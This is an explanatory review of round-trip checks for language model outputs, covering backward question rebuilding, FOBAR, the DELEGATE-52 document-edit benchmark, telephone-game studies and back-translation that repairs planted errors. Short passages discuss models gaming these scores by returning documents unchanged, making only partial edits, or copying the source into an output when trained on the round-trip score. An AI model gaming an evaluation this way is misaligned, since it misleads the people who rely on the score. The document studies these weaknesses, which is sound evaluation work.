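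The examples in the prompt can also hide an error. After several questions about capitals, a model that sees only the wrong answer "Sydney" will probably ask for the capital of Australia to fit the pattern. Partly false answers are also hard to catch. Yehuda and colleagues found that a cast list with one invented actor could still lead back to the right film, because the other names were enough to identify it.

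*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) removes the resemblance between question and answer before looking for signs of error. It does this by taking a model's internal representation of the answer and subtracting the part that points in the same direction as the question. On biomedical questions unlike those used to develop the detector, this beat the strongest comparable method by up to 21 percentage points. Unlike a round trip, it needs access to the model's internals.

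Models struggle to write questions for numerical answers, even when any valid question is accepted. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models an answer and asked for a question that has that answer. The models did this slightly better than they answered questions when the answer was a name or other text, but much worse when it was a number, by more than 80 percentage points for some models. Given 488, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. A bad question rebuilt from a numerical answer may therefore reflect only the backward model's weakness.

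Balepur and colleagues then had each model answer its own question and checked whether it got back to the answer it started from. This check doesn't require each answer to have only one question, but it wouldn't catch the false cast above. "Tom Hanks and Tim Allen" leads to a question about Toy Story, and answering that question correctly leads back to the same two actors.

### Rebuilding a problem from its solution

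A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains much more of the question than the final number does. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to find out whether a model misread the problem. The model rebuilds the problem from its own solution, then splits the original and the rebuilt version into lists of conditions. It checks whether each condition on either list follows from the other list, and compares what the two versions ask for. If anything differs, the model receives a list of the differences and revises its solution.

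In one example, Mary receives 18 new potted plants and already has 2 on each of 40 window ledges. She plans to give away one from each ledge. ChatGPT left out the new plants and calculated 80 − 40 = 40, but the correct answer was 58. The problem rebuilt from ChatGPT's answer also lacked the 18 plants, which exposed the omission.

The check helped only when ChatGPT compared the original and rebuilt problems one condition at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 79.0% without the check, 82.0% with this comparison, and 74.2% when it compared the two problems as whole texts.

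Xue and colleagues also examined 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The method found the cause in 26 of the 45 cases where ChatGPT had overlooked a condition, invented one or misunderstood the question. It found none of the other 55 errors, which included mistakes in calculation and logic. The method tests whether a solution addresses the right problem, so a solution can pass and still be wrong. For example, if ChatGPT had written 2 × 40 = 90, its solution would still mention 2 plants on each of 40 ledges, and the rebuilt problem would be the same.

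*Opt-Verifier* (2026) makes a similar comparison for optimization problems. It translates a finished mathematical model back into a description of its structure and compares that description with the structure taken from the original problem to find missing variables or constraints.

### Hiding one number

*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FOBAR, a method for testing the final number itself. FOBAR replaces one of the numbers in the problem with $x$, gives the model a candidate answer, and asks for the value of $x$. If the model returns the original number, the candidate gets a vote.

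One of their problems is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The correct answer is 21, because 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. In 40 attempts, the model answered 21 only 16 times and 23, the middle number, 24 times, so a majority vote would choose the wrong answer.

The backward question changes the sum to $x$ and supplies the smallest number:

$$21+23+25 = 69, \qquad 23+25+27 = 75.$$

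Given 21 as the answer, all ten backward attempts returned 69, the number in the original problem. Given 23, all ten returned 75, so 23, the wrong answer, got no votes.

FOBAR combines the two kinds of evidence. If $P_F(a)$ is answer $a$'s share of the ordinary votes and $P_B(a)$ is its share of the backward votes, the score is

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{P_F(a)\,P_B(a)}.$$

For 21 this gives $\sqrt{0.4 \times 1}$, or 0.63, and for 23 it gives almost 0, so FOBAR chooses 21.

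Hiding a number works better than guessing the whole question because the backward model must assume that the candidate is right and solve for $x$. It can't just copy the missing number from the answer. Suppose $f(x)$ is the correct answer when the hidden number is $x$ and everything else stays the same. The values that fit a candidate $a$ are

$$S(a) = \{x : f(x) = a\}.$$

Let $x_0$ be the original number. If $a$ is wrong, $x_0$ can't be in $S(a)$, because it leads to a different answer. With a perfect solver, the check would therefore never pass a wrong answer. If $a$ is right, $x_0$ is in $S(a)$, but the solver is guaranteed to return it only if no other value fits, that is, if the inverse is well defined.

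Rounding often breaks this condition. If 100 pupils travel in buses with 30 seats each, they need 4 buses, but so would any number of pupils from 91 to 120. A model that knows only the answer can't recover the 100, so the correct answer may fail the check. It can't recover irrelevant numbers either. Jiang and colleagues argue that these do little harm when the aim is to choose between candidate answers, because the model is unlikely to recover them from any candidate.

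*ReverseMath* (2026) creates new mathematics problems by hiding a value, and has a model screen each problem for multiple possible solutions or text that reveals the hidden value. The same screening would be useful before a round-trip check, since multiple solutions make good answers fail and revealing the value makes bad ones pass.

Real models aren't perfect solvers. Jiang and colleagues found that correct candidates led to the hidden number only about twice as often as wrong ones did. This may be partly because a model can misread a problem the same way in both directions. Suppose it leaves out Mary's 18 new plants again when it tests the wrong answer, 40. If the hidden number is the 2 plants on each ledge, it will solve $40x - 40 = 40$ and get 2, which seems to confirm the answer. Hiding the 18 would expose the error, because $x + 80 - 40 = 40$ gives 0 instead of 18. FOBAR hides each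 number in turn, so it is more likely to catch such an error.

The backward check can still favor a wrong answer because of how the answer is written. In a problem about 15 dimes and 4 dimes, the correct answer was 1.9, in dollars, but the backward votes favored 190 by 57% to 43%. Without a unit, 190 is easy to read as cents, and 190 cents leads back to the right number of dimes. The combined score chose 1.9 because the ordinary votes favored it strongly enough.

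*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the principle beyond numbers. It divides a task's input into a known and an unknown part, and asks the model to restore only the unknown part from the output and the known part, so the task as a whole doesn't have to be reversible. The paper reports that using the method to choose among outputs raised performance by 9.3 points. For ordinary questions, it is difficult to decide what to hide. Jiang and colleagues left commonsense questions for later work because it is harder to tell which words carry the necessary information.

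### Compared with sampling more answers

An alternative to working backward is *self-consistency*, in which an evaluator samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. The table shows average accuracy in Jiang and colleagues' tests on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Majority vote | Backward votes only | FOBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
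| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.4% |

FOBAR removes a smaller share of errors as models improve. It removed about 11% of the errors left by the majority vote for text-davinci-003, but only 3% for GPT-4. It also needs more attempts than the majority vote, which used ten in total for GPT-4. A GSM8K problem contains 3.8 numbers on average, and FOBAR makes eight attempts to recover each one, so testing a single candidate takes about 30 attempts. However, using the extra attempts for more votes would have helped little, because accuracy soon stopped rising as votes were added.

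Xue and colleagues compared methods that used nearly the same number of tokens. A majority vote over 30 solutions averaged 83.5% on seven sets of problems. Running RCoT three times and combining the results averaged 84.5%, for slightly fewer tokens. A single run of RCoT used fewer tokens still but reached only 79.4%.

*CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) samples five solutions and accepts an answer that gets at least three votes. If none does, it rebuilds the question from each solution and chooses the solution whose question is closest to the original. Kim and Yoon tested models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. Two of these models couldn't write suitable questions even from correct solutions, so Kim and Yoon trained a separate small model to write the questions.

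On GSM8K, 36.5% of problems had no majority answer. For those problems, the most common answer was right 19.2% of the time and CCQA's choice 22.1%. The gain was larger on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, where accuracy in such cases rose from 36.9% to 48.0%. But five yes/no answers always produce a majority, so these cases must include outputs that were neither yes nor no. CCQA may have gained there mainly by avoiding those outputs.

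*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples only makes majority voting more certain to choose it. The paper also found that neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about its words could identify the problems on which voting would help. A backward check can overrule the majority, as it did with the three odd numbers, but only if at least one sample is right. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, majority voting failed on 505 problems. No sample had the correct answer for 211 of them, and FOBAR solved 54 of the other 294.

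## Repeated round trips

Most of the checks described so far make one trip and stop. A strong model may lose so little in one trip that its score is hard to tell from a perfect one, so some researchers feed the reconstruction back in as the next source and keep going. With $x_0$ for the original text and $F_i$ and $B_i$ for the forward and backward steps of trip $i$, the chain and its score after $n$ trips are

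$$x_i = B_i(F_i(x_{i-1})), \qquad R_n = \mathrm{sim}(x_0, x_n).$$

Each trip's output is compared with the original, so an error from the first trip still lowers the score after the tenth unless a later trip repairs it. If a model keeps a constant share $r$ of the content on every trip, its score after $n$ trips is $r^n$. A model that keeps 99% and one that keeps 95% are four points apart after one trip, but about 31 points apart after ten (90.4% and 59.9%).

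Chaining round trips suits tasks in which no information should be lost. A summary discards most of an article on the first trip, so later trips would mainly measure how well the model preserves details it made up when rebuilding the article.

### Editing documents and undoing the edits

The largest test of this kind is DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of reversible edits that Laban, Schnabel and Neville published in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It simulates a person who asks a model for a long series of changes and doesn't check the document in between. Its 310 work environments cover 52 kinds of document. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, about seven edits on average, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't need.

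Each edit has a forward instruction and a backward instruction that reverses it. For an accounting ledger, the forward instruction might be to split the entries into separate files by expense category, and the backward instruction to merge the files into one ledger. Each step runs in a fresh session. According to Laban's comments in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, the models aren't told whether they are making a change or reversing one.

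Many ordinary edits lose information. Rearranging the sections of a report, for instance, destroys their original order. The designers often solved this by having the model save the missing information, such as a list of the original order, in a separate file that the backward step can read. They excluded edits that could not be reversed even with such a file, and vague requests such as improving the writing style, which have no single inverse. A perfect model should therefore score 100 after any number of round trips.

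A standard run has ten trips, or 20 interactions. The edits come in random order, and the cycle starts again once the model has done them all. After each trip, the parser for that kind of document compares the result with the original.

### Scores after ten trips

The researchers tested 19 models, the newest from March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 80.9 out of 100 after ten round trips, and the average for all 19 was about 50. Python code was the only kind of document on which most models scored at least 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level on 11 of the 52 kinds.

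The table shows four OpenAI models. The last column gives the score each model would have reached if it had kept losing content at the same rate as on its first round trip.

| Model | After 1 trip | After 5 trips | After 10 trips | Constant loss, 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 38.1 |
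| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 30.8 |

When these four models could run Python and read and write files, they scored about six points lower on average. Laban told VentureBeat that models often can't write a reliable program for an unfamiliar file format, so they rewrite the whole file instead. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) cautions that this simple setup doesn't represent commercial systems, which often add verification steps and specialized tools. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of whether models complete their tasks.

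The scores also cover only models available in early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored 71.5. Laban expects models to reach the top of the scale soon if that pace continues.

### Sudden drops

Average scores fall smoothly, but on individual documents, models often complete several trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. A good result after five trips is therefore weak evidence that the sixth will go well. The researchers call any drop of at least ten points in a single trip a critical failure. These failures account for 80% to 98% of the points lost, depending on the model. By the tenth trip, 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one.

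To separate missing content from wrong content, the researchers counted elements such as ledger entries or ingredients in 38 kinds of document. If the original has $n$ elements, the reconstruction has $\hat{n}$, and the score is $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$c = \min(\hat{n}/n,\,1), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1-c, \qquad \text{corruption} = c-s.$$

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.80, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for 0.15. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weaker models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. A reader may notice that a ledger is shorter, but has to check the entries to find a changed amount.

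The method can misclassify deletion as corruption. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the number of entries stays the same, so the whole loss counts as corruption. A separate analysis labeled failures by type and found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28% to 43% of failures.

### Why the losses slow down

GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content on its first trip. At that rate, $0.943^{10}$, or about 56%, would have remained after ten trips, but it scored 71.5. Its loss as a share of what remained shrank on almost every trip and was 0.8% on the tenth.

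Differences between documents can explain much of this. In a hypothetical set where two thirds of the documents lose nothing and the other third lose 17.1% of their remaining content on every trip, the average score after one trip is 94.3, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten trips it is 71.8, because the documents that lose content have little left to lose and the rest are still intact. The hypothetical average stays within about a point of GPT 5.4's actual score at every trip.

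The critical failures also suggest that some documents are much more fragile than others. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of runs on the first trip. If every run had faced that risk on every trip, 78% would have had at least one by the tenth trip, but only 55.2% did.

The mixture is too simple, though. When the researchers extended the runs to 50 trips, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7, which couldn't happen if two thirds of the documents never degraded. That score is still far above the 5 or so that a constant loss of 5.7% per trip would have left.

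Repeating edits probably also slows the losses. With about seven edits per environment, the last few trips usually repeat earlier edits, and the extension to 50 trips added no new edits. In a separate experiment on 50 kinds of document, models repeated one edit and its inverse ten times instead of rotating through several. GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after ten trips with one edit and 66.9 with rotation. The other three models in the table scored 18 to 23 points lower with rotation.

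The researchers attribute the gap to each new kind of edit introducing its own errors, while a model that repeats an edit settles into a stable cycle. Averaging also accounts for part of the gap. Suppose one of six edits lowers a document's score by 30 points the first time and the other five do no harm. Testing each edit in its own chain gives an average loss of five points, but a chain that rotates through all six loses 30. An evaluator who repeats only one easy edit could therefore greatly overestimate how well a model would handle a variety of edits.

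### What one trip fails to predict

The four OpenAI models kept the same order relative to each other from the first trip to the tenth, but GPT 5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet changed places on critical failures. After one trip, 14.9% of GPT 5's runs had included a critical failure, compared with 17.0% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's. After ten trips, the figures were 71.5% and 53.2%. Anyone who chose between the two by their results after one trip would have picked the model that failed more often by the tenth.

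A single trip also understates how much document length and irrelevant files affect the score. The researchers gave GPT 5.4 shorter and longer versions of five kinds of document, with the same edits for each length. After one trip, documents of 1,000 tokens scored 97.3 and those of 10,000 tokens scored 90.1. After ten trips, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Removing the irrelevant files from the main test raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one trip and by 6.3 after ten.

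### Whether the models really made the edits

A model could score 100 by returning every document unchanged. To check how often models skipped the edit, the researchers had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 steps from trips with high, middling and low scores. Models attempted the edit at least partly in 93.8% of these steps. In trips that scored below 20, they attempted 82.3%, so most low scores came from failed attempts.

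However, 16.7% of all steps were partial attempts. A partial edit changes less and is probably easier to undo, which may make the scores slightly too high. In trips that scored 98 or more, 9.5% of steps were partial. The judge assessed only whether the model had tried to follow the instruction, so the audit doesn't show how many of the edits were correct.

The benchmark also assumes that an error in the forward step survives the backward step, and that two errors almost never cancel out. The researchers argue that language models are too random to make errors that systematically cancel, and report that low scores matched real damage when they inspected the documents. But inspecting low-scoring documents can't reveal errors that disappeared on the way back, because those round trips score well. Systematic cancellation occurs in other round trips, such as when a model misreads a logical formula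 in the same way in both directions.

The reported drops in GPT 5.4's runs add up to 32.7 points on average, but its final score was only 28.5 points below 100. Later trips must have restored about four points, whether by chance or because a model repaired a fault it came across.

### A tree of translations and programs

*ConsistencyChecker* follows many routes at once instead of a single chain. In its translation test, a model translates an English paragraph into French, Spanish and German, then translates each version back, producing three new English texts. It repeats the process on each new text until there are 27 texts that have each made three round trips. The score is their average similarity to the original paragraph, usually measured with embeddings. Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the tested models, wrote ten new starting paragraphs, so no model could have memorized them from a published benchmark.

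The tree helps show where a loss occurred. In one case, Qwen-2.5-7B shortened a paragraph from about 290 tokens to about 40 on its first trip through French, and later texts on that branch were no better. Similarity stayed above 0.86 on the German and Spanish branches. A single chain that began with French would have made the model look uniformly bad.

In the programming test, models rewrite the solution to a hard problem using a different method, then change it back. The evaluator runs the original and final programs on the same 20 inputs and compares their outputs. On BLEU, which was used to score the similarity of the outputs, the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, scored 79.1 after one trip and Qwen-2.5-32B scored 79.2. After three trips, they scored 23.3 and 64.3. One trip can fail to separate a weak model from a strong one, and these scores are even clearer evidence of that than the DELEGATE-52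 results.

The apparent size of the loss depends on the measure. After three translation trips, GPT-4o-mini scored 98.0 with embeddings and 68.0 with BLEU. Some of the gap must come from harmless rewording, which lowers the BLEU score, and some may come from errors that the embedding score doesn't reflect.

*ConsistencyChecker* checks its scores against automatic rankings from a 2024 translation contest. The correlation was above 0.7 for four of five language pairs. For Czech to Ukrainian, the published scores of six models have a correlation of 0.998 with scores from CometKiwi, a model that estimates translation quality without a reference. But one model, Phi-3-Medium, scored far worse than the rest on both measures. Without it, the correlation is 0.68, based on only five models.

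The starting texts can matter too. On paragraphs written by Qwen-2.5-72B, LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 71.9 and the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 67.5. On paragraphs written by Qwen-2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-70B scored 30.8 and LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 61.7.

### Telephone games

Several studies have tested language models with a version of telephone, the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. Some studies translated a text back and forth, and others asked each model to pass the text on or rephrase it.

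In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A third model counted the facts in each version that the original supported. News articles lost facts roughly five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French.

One of their examples starts with a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the text describes a bus being fined $50,000. After 100, it describes a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock, and it has added an explosion. The number 50,000 survives, but its currency and meaning have changed, so counting the numbers that come back would miss most of the damage.

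Mixing models had no consistent effect. When the two models took turns at random, the French chains were slightly worse than with either model alone. The Thai chains were better than with the weaker model but worse than with the stronger one. Mohamed and colleagues also found that a lower temperature and stricter translation instructions reduced the distortion but didn't prevent it.

Instructions can also affect results in relays without translation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to pass a message on "as accurately as possible" may make them seem to retain more than they otherwise would. Its replication of an earlier telephone game therefore includes chains in which the models receive only the basic task.

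*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracks the length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity of texts as models pass them on. Biases too small to notice in one output can build up and pull texts toward "attractor states". A chain may therefore stop changing because it has reached wording that the model can easily reproduce, even if the content is no longer accurate.

People may not notice the damage. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read either an original text or a version that had passed through models 100 times. They found the passed-on versions more polished and credible, even though they conveyed less accurate factual information and fewer points of view.

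### Judging one output from a chain

A chain of round trips is scored only on its reconstructions, but the user who asked for an edit receives the output of a forward step. Suppose a model splits a ledger into files by category and puts a hotel bill under office supplies. Merging the files returns the bill to the ledger, so the trip scores 100 if nothing else has changed. The office supplies file the user receives is still wrong, and nine more perfect trips wouldn't reveal the error.

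A falling score is also hard to trace to a particular output. Comparing scores before and after a trip shows when the damage appeared but, as with a single trip, not which step caused it. Later outputs start from a document that is already damaged, and sometimes the next edit is impossible because earlier steps removed the entries it refers to. To grade the model's seventh edit, an evaluator would have to compare that edit's input with its output directly.

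## Errors the backward step hides or adds

A round-trip check scores only the reconstruction, so the backward model's behavior also affects the output's score. The backward model can hide an error by correcting it, by reproducing a memorized source, or by misreading the output in the same way as the model that wrote it. It can also add new errors, which lower the score of a good output.

### Repairing the output

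When an output contains a mistake, the backward model can either reproduce the mistake or write what the source probably said. Probability often favors the second. For a source $x$ and an output $y$,

$$p(x\mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The first factor on the right is how common such a source is, and the second is how likely that source was to lead to this output. Suppose that 98% of the instructions in a machine manual say "must" and 2% say "should". Translators use a weaker word for 10% of the "must" sentences and for 90% of the "should" sentences. When a translation contains the weaker word, the original said "must" in 0.098/(0.098 + 0.018), or 84%, of cases. A model that has learned these frequencies will write "must" when it rebuilds the source, which hides a translator's mistake. Models that are better at guessing sources are therefore worse at revealing this kind of error.

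*Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using round trips to fix faulty programs. At each step, a model tends to choose the most probable code, and common code patterns are mostly free of bugs. The paper compares this to regression toward the mean. In a round-trip check, however, the same tendency could hide an error by turning a slightly wrong description back into the right program.

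### Planted errors in machine manuals

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, October 2026) measured repair directly. The study used published manuals for agricultural machines, all from one manufacturer. Oksanen planted 5,332 errors, one per passage, in translations of two manuals, which together covered 24 languages. Oksanen used simple rules to change numbers and units, and a language model to plant the other errors.

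The open model EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct then translated the passages back into English, first as released and again after fine-tuning on ten of the manufacturer's other manuals. A program counted an error as detected if it appeared in the back-translation. Oksanen also tested the same model as a *checker*, which reads the English manual and the translation together and reports any difference. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each method detected, with the fine-tuned figures averaged over three training runs.

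| Planted error | Back-translation, as released | Back-translation, fine-tuned | Checker, as released | Checker, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number (30 hours becomes 300) | 97 | 93 | 26 | 85 |
| Unit (85 Nm becomes 85 N) | 100 | 88 | 15 | 62 |
| Opposite word ("off" becomes "on") | 70 | 60 | 17 | 93 |
| Weakened obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 94 | 30 | 20 | 96 |
| Missing negation ("must not" becomes "may") | 85 | 66 | 28 | 98 |
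| All of these | 87 | 67 | 22 | 90 |

The totals leave out 1,013 errors in which a condition such as "after cleaning" had disappeared, because the program could not reliably tell whether the back-translation still contained the condition.

In one passage, the English manual says that used oil "must be collected and disposed of". The altered Estonian version weakened this to "should", but the fine-tuned model's back-translation had "must" again. The model restored 3% of weakened obligations to their original strength before fine-tuning and 62% after. In a blind check of a small sample, Oksanen found the weakened obligation in all nine back-translations from the released model and in none of the nine from the fine-tuned one.

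The fine-tuned version hid more errors but scored higher overall on COMET, a trained model commonly used to score translations, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked it. The COMET score for back-translations of the unaltered manuals was 80.0 before fine-tuning and 84.9 after it. Most of the gain came from passages similar to those in the training manuals. On new passages, the score rose by only 0.7 points, and the share of back-translations that a judging model considered equivalent to the English fell from 80.5% to 67.8%.

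The training data helps explain this. In 40% of the pairs where the English contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other language would not have contained one, often because that language uses a plain imperative in such instructions. The model could therefore learn to write "must" even when the translation contained no obligation. Memorization of particular sentences also seems to contribute. The fine-tuned model hid 71% to 73% of weakened obligations in passages close to the training text, compared with 37% to 49% in new passages.

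The checker improved because its training rewarded it for finding differences. It learned from 17,295 examples, about half of which contained planted errors. It still never detected a change from "Nm" to "N", and it caught only 4% to 55% of numbers that were ten times too small, depending on the training run. A simple program that compared numbers and units caught every planted error of those two types.

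The checker did much worse on real text. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and Oksanen found a real difference in only one. Ten of the false alerts came from *tulee*, a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, which the checker took to mean "should". The study also covers only one manufacturer and one small model, and it used a program in place of the human reviewer. The results don't show that a checker is always better than back-translation, because the two methods used different training data and back-translation was far better without fine-tuning.

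### Keeping the backward model literal

Telling a model to translate literally does not reliably prevent it from repairing errors. Oksanen's prompt told the model to translate exactly and correct nothing, but the fine-tuned version still repaired errors. Skorobogat and colleagues found that strong general models often preserve awkward wording when told to translate faithfully, so repair may be less common in models without specialized training. Oksanen also cites two user studies in which back-translation by general systems helped people. Mehandru and colleagues (2023) found that it helped physicians catch a critical error in medication instructions more often than an automatic quality estimate did. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) found that it improved English speakers' decisions about sharing Spanish translations more than the other kinds of feedback they tested.

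Researchers who translate questionnaires try to keep back-translators from repairing errors by choosing people who don't know the subject. *The supportive care needs survey short form 34 (SCNS-SF34)*, a Nepali translation of a questionnaire for cancer patients, required back-translators who had not seen the original and had no medical background. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Face Validity of the Functional Mobility Assessment* also used non-experts, to reveal unexpected meanings. But one of them returned the title as "Functional Mobility Evaluation" and the other as "Functional Mobility Assessment", and the team chose the second because it was closer to the original. The difference is harmless here, but choosing the closer version would also discard evidence of real errors.

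For an automated check, the nearest equivalent is a general model with no extra training on similar documents. It should also get as little surrounding text as the task allows, since context helps it guess what was in the source.

### Sources the model remembers

A backward model that saw the source in training may be able to rebuild it without relying on the output. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, which is essentially the backward step for a summary. Given only summaries of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of a book's words, including single passages of more than 460 words.

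A single reconstruction would usually contain much less verbatim text, because the researchers sampled 100 attempts per excerpt. They counted any run of at least five matching words. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of the words on average and never more than 26 in a row. Verbatim recall is therefore unlikely to distort most checks that use an ordinary chatbot, though the model may still reproduce the plot or the characters' names from its training data. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, carry a greater risk and are common in tests that measure how predictable a source is. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced far more than its instruction-tuned version.

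One fine-tuned model produced the same passage from *Midnight's Children* in response to 23 different prompts, so even a summary of the wrong scene may lead a model to reproduce real text from the book.

Switching to another company's model offers little protection. Across books, the shares that the three models reproduced had pairwise correlations of at least 0.90. Unpublished documents, or documents written after the model's training, are a better control. Skorobogat and colleagues built their benchmark from new texts for this reason, and *M-GATE* keeps its test sentences private, although this prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

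A new document can contain passages copied from older ones. In one of Oksanen's two test manuals, 69% of the passages also appeared word for word in the training manuals, and in the other, 42% did. An evaluator should therefore check the publication date and also search for copied passages.

If the source has to be a well-known text, the evaluator can run the backward step with only its title and author. This blind baseline shows how much the model remembers. The evaluator can also change a few facts in the source before the forward step. For example, if the evaluator changes the date in a museum notice from 4 May to 9 May and the summary repeats 9 May, a model that writes 4 May in the reconstruction must have taken it from memory or another source.

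### Outputs that carry the source along

An output that contains the whole source can get a perfect score and still be useless. Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model asked to describe a program could repeat the code instead, so the backward model would only have to copy it. They consider this unlikely with ordinary models, but training a model on the round-trip score could encourage it. Partial copying is more common, as when a translator leaves a difficult word in the original language.

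Length caps help prevent copying when the output should be shorter than the source, but a fixed cap, such as Allamanis and colleagues' 128 characters, still lets a model copy a very short source. A cap set as a share of the source's length, such as a quarter, would prevent complete copying at any length. If the cap is too tight, though, good descriptions will score lower because they leave out necessary details.

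A length cap doesn't help with translation, because a translation is usually about as long as its source. A program can instead check that the output is in the right language and count the words it shares with the source. The count should exclude names and numbers, since translators often keep them unchanged.

Edits need a different control, because most of the document is supposed to stay the same. A program can first reject any output identical to its input. A judge can then check whether the model attempted the edit, as in the audit of the reversible document edits. Scoring only the parts that the edit should have changed also helps. When Allamanis and colleagues replaced the descriptions of code edits with the single word "Edit.", Gemini Pro reproduced about 0.5% of the edits exactly, compared with 12.9% when it had the descriptions.

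### One model or two

When the same model does both steps, its mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a model treats the French word *actuellement*, which means "currently", as if it meant "actually". It will translate "actually" as *actuellement*, then translate *actuellement* back as "actually". The English matches the original even though the French is wrong. A second model that translates *actuellement* correctly would return "currently" and expose the mistake.

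Allamanis and colleagues nevertheless recommend using one model for both steps when comparing models. A model that writes code well will produce poor code from another model's poor descriptions, and so seem worse than it is. Even a capable model may misinterpret another capable model's style of description. With one model in both roles, the score reflects only that model. It also rewards models that can both describe and write code, which Allamanis and colleagues acknowledge is a disadvantage for anyone interested in only one of those skills.

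Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) give a reason to distrust a model's agreement with itself in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. They asked ten models to produce something with a particular property, then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then answered it. They then compared the models' consistency with how often the models reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

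The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. They measured consistency on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their estimate implies that a model scoring 0.2 higher has about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

The evidence is limited. With ten models, the result is only moderately significant (p = 0.036), and within a single model, consistency didn't predict which medical concepts would cause mistakes. The researchers could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to approve of everything. They also had models judge outputs rather than rebuild sources. The result does not necessarily conflict with Allamanis and colleagues' finding that round-trip scores rise with coding ability, because their models varied widely in ability. The ten models here averaged 90%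 on the exam questions, so there was little difference in knowledge for consistency to reflect.

Using one model in both roles is reasonable for ranking models on a combined skill, but to judge a particular output, it is safer to use a backward model that didn't write it. The second model won't be fully independent of the first. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes.

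### Finding the step at fault

A low score doesn't show which step was at fault, and people who translate questionnaires have the same problem. In *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation of the “Protocolo de Avaliação Miofuncional Orofacial MBGR”*, two people independently translated 1,618 words and phrases of a medical assessment from English back into Portuguese. They disagreed on 27.5% of them, mostly because they had chosen different synonyms. But comparing their versions with the original also revealed real errors, such as the English "uncontrolled sneezing" for a Portuguese phrase that means sneezing in bursts.

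Pairing each of several forward models with each of several backward models can separate the effects of the two steps. For example, models A and B could each describe the same programs, then each rebuild them from both sets of descriptions.

| | Rebuilt by A | Rebuilt by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by A | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.725 |
| Described by B | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 |

In ordinary round trips, where each model rebuilds programs from its own descriptions, model A scores 0.60 and model B scores 0.80. A scores lower because it is worse at writing code, even though its descriptions lead to better programs whichever model rebuilds from them.

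The same table can reveal whether models do unusually well with their own outputs. If $s_{ij}$ is the score when model $i$ describes and model $j$ rebuilds, the advantage is

$$s_{AA}+s_{BB}-s_{AB}-s_{BA}.$$

In this example, the result is 0.60 + 0.80 − 0.85 − 0.55 = 0. A clearly positive result would mean that the models rebuild their own descriptions better than expected from their separate skills at describing and rebuilding. A model might make the same mistakes in both steps, or it might use wording that other models interpret poorly. A person would have to read some of the descriptions to find out which.

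For a single output, only the backward model can vary, so the evaluator looks for facts missing from every reconstruction. Pairing every forward model with every backward model takes many runs, since five of each make 25 combinations, and it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

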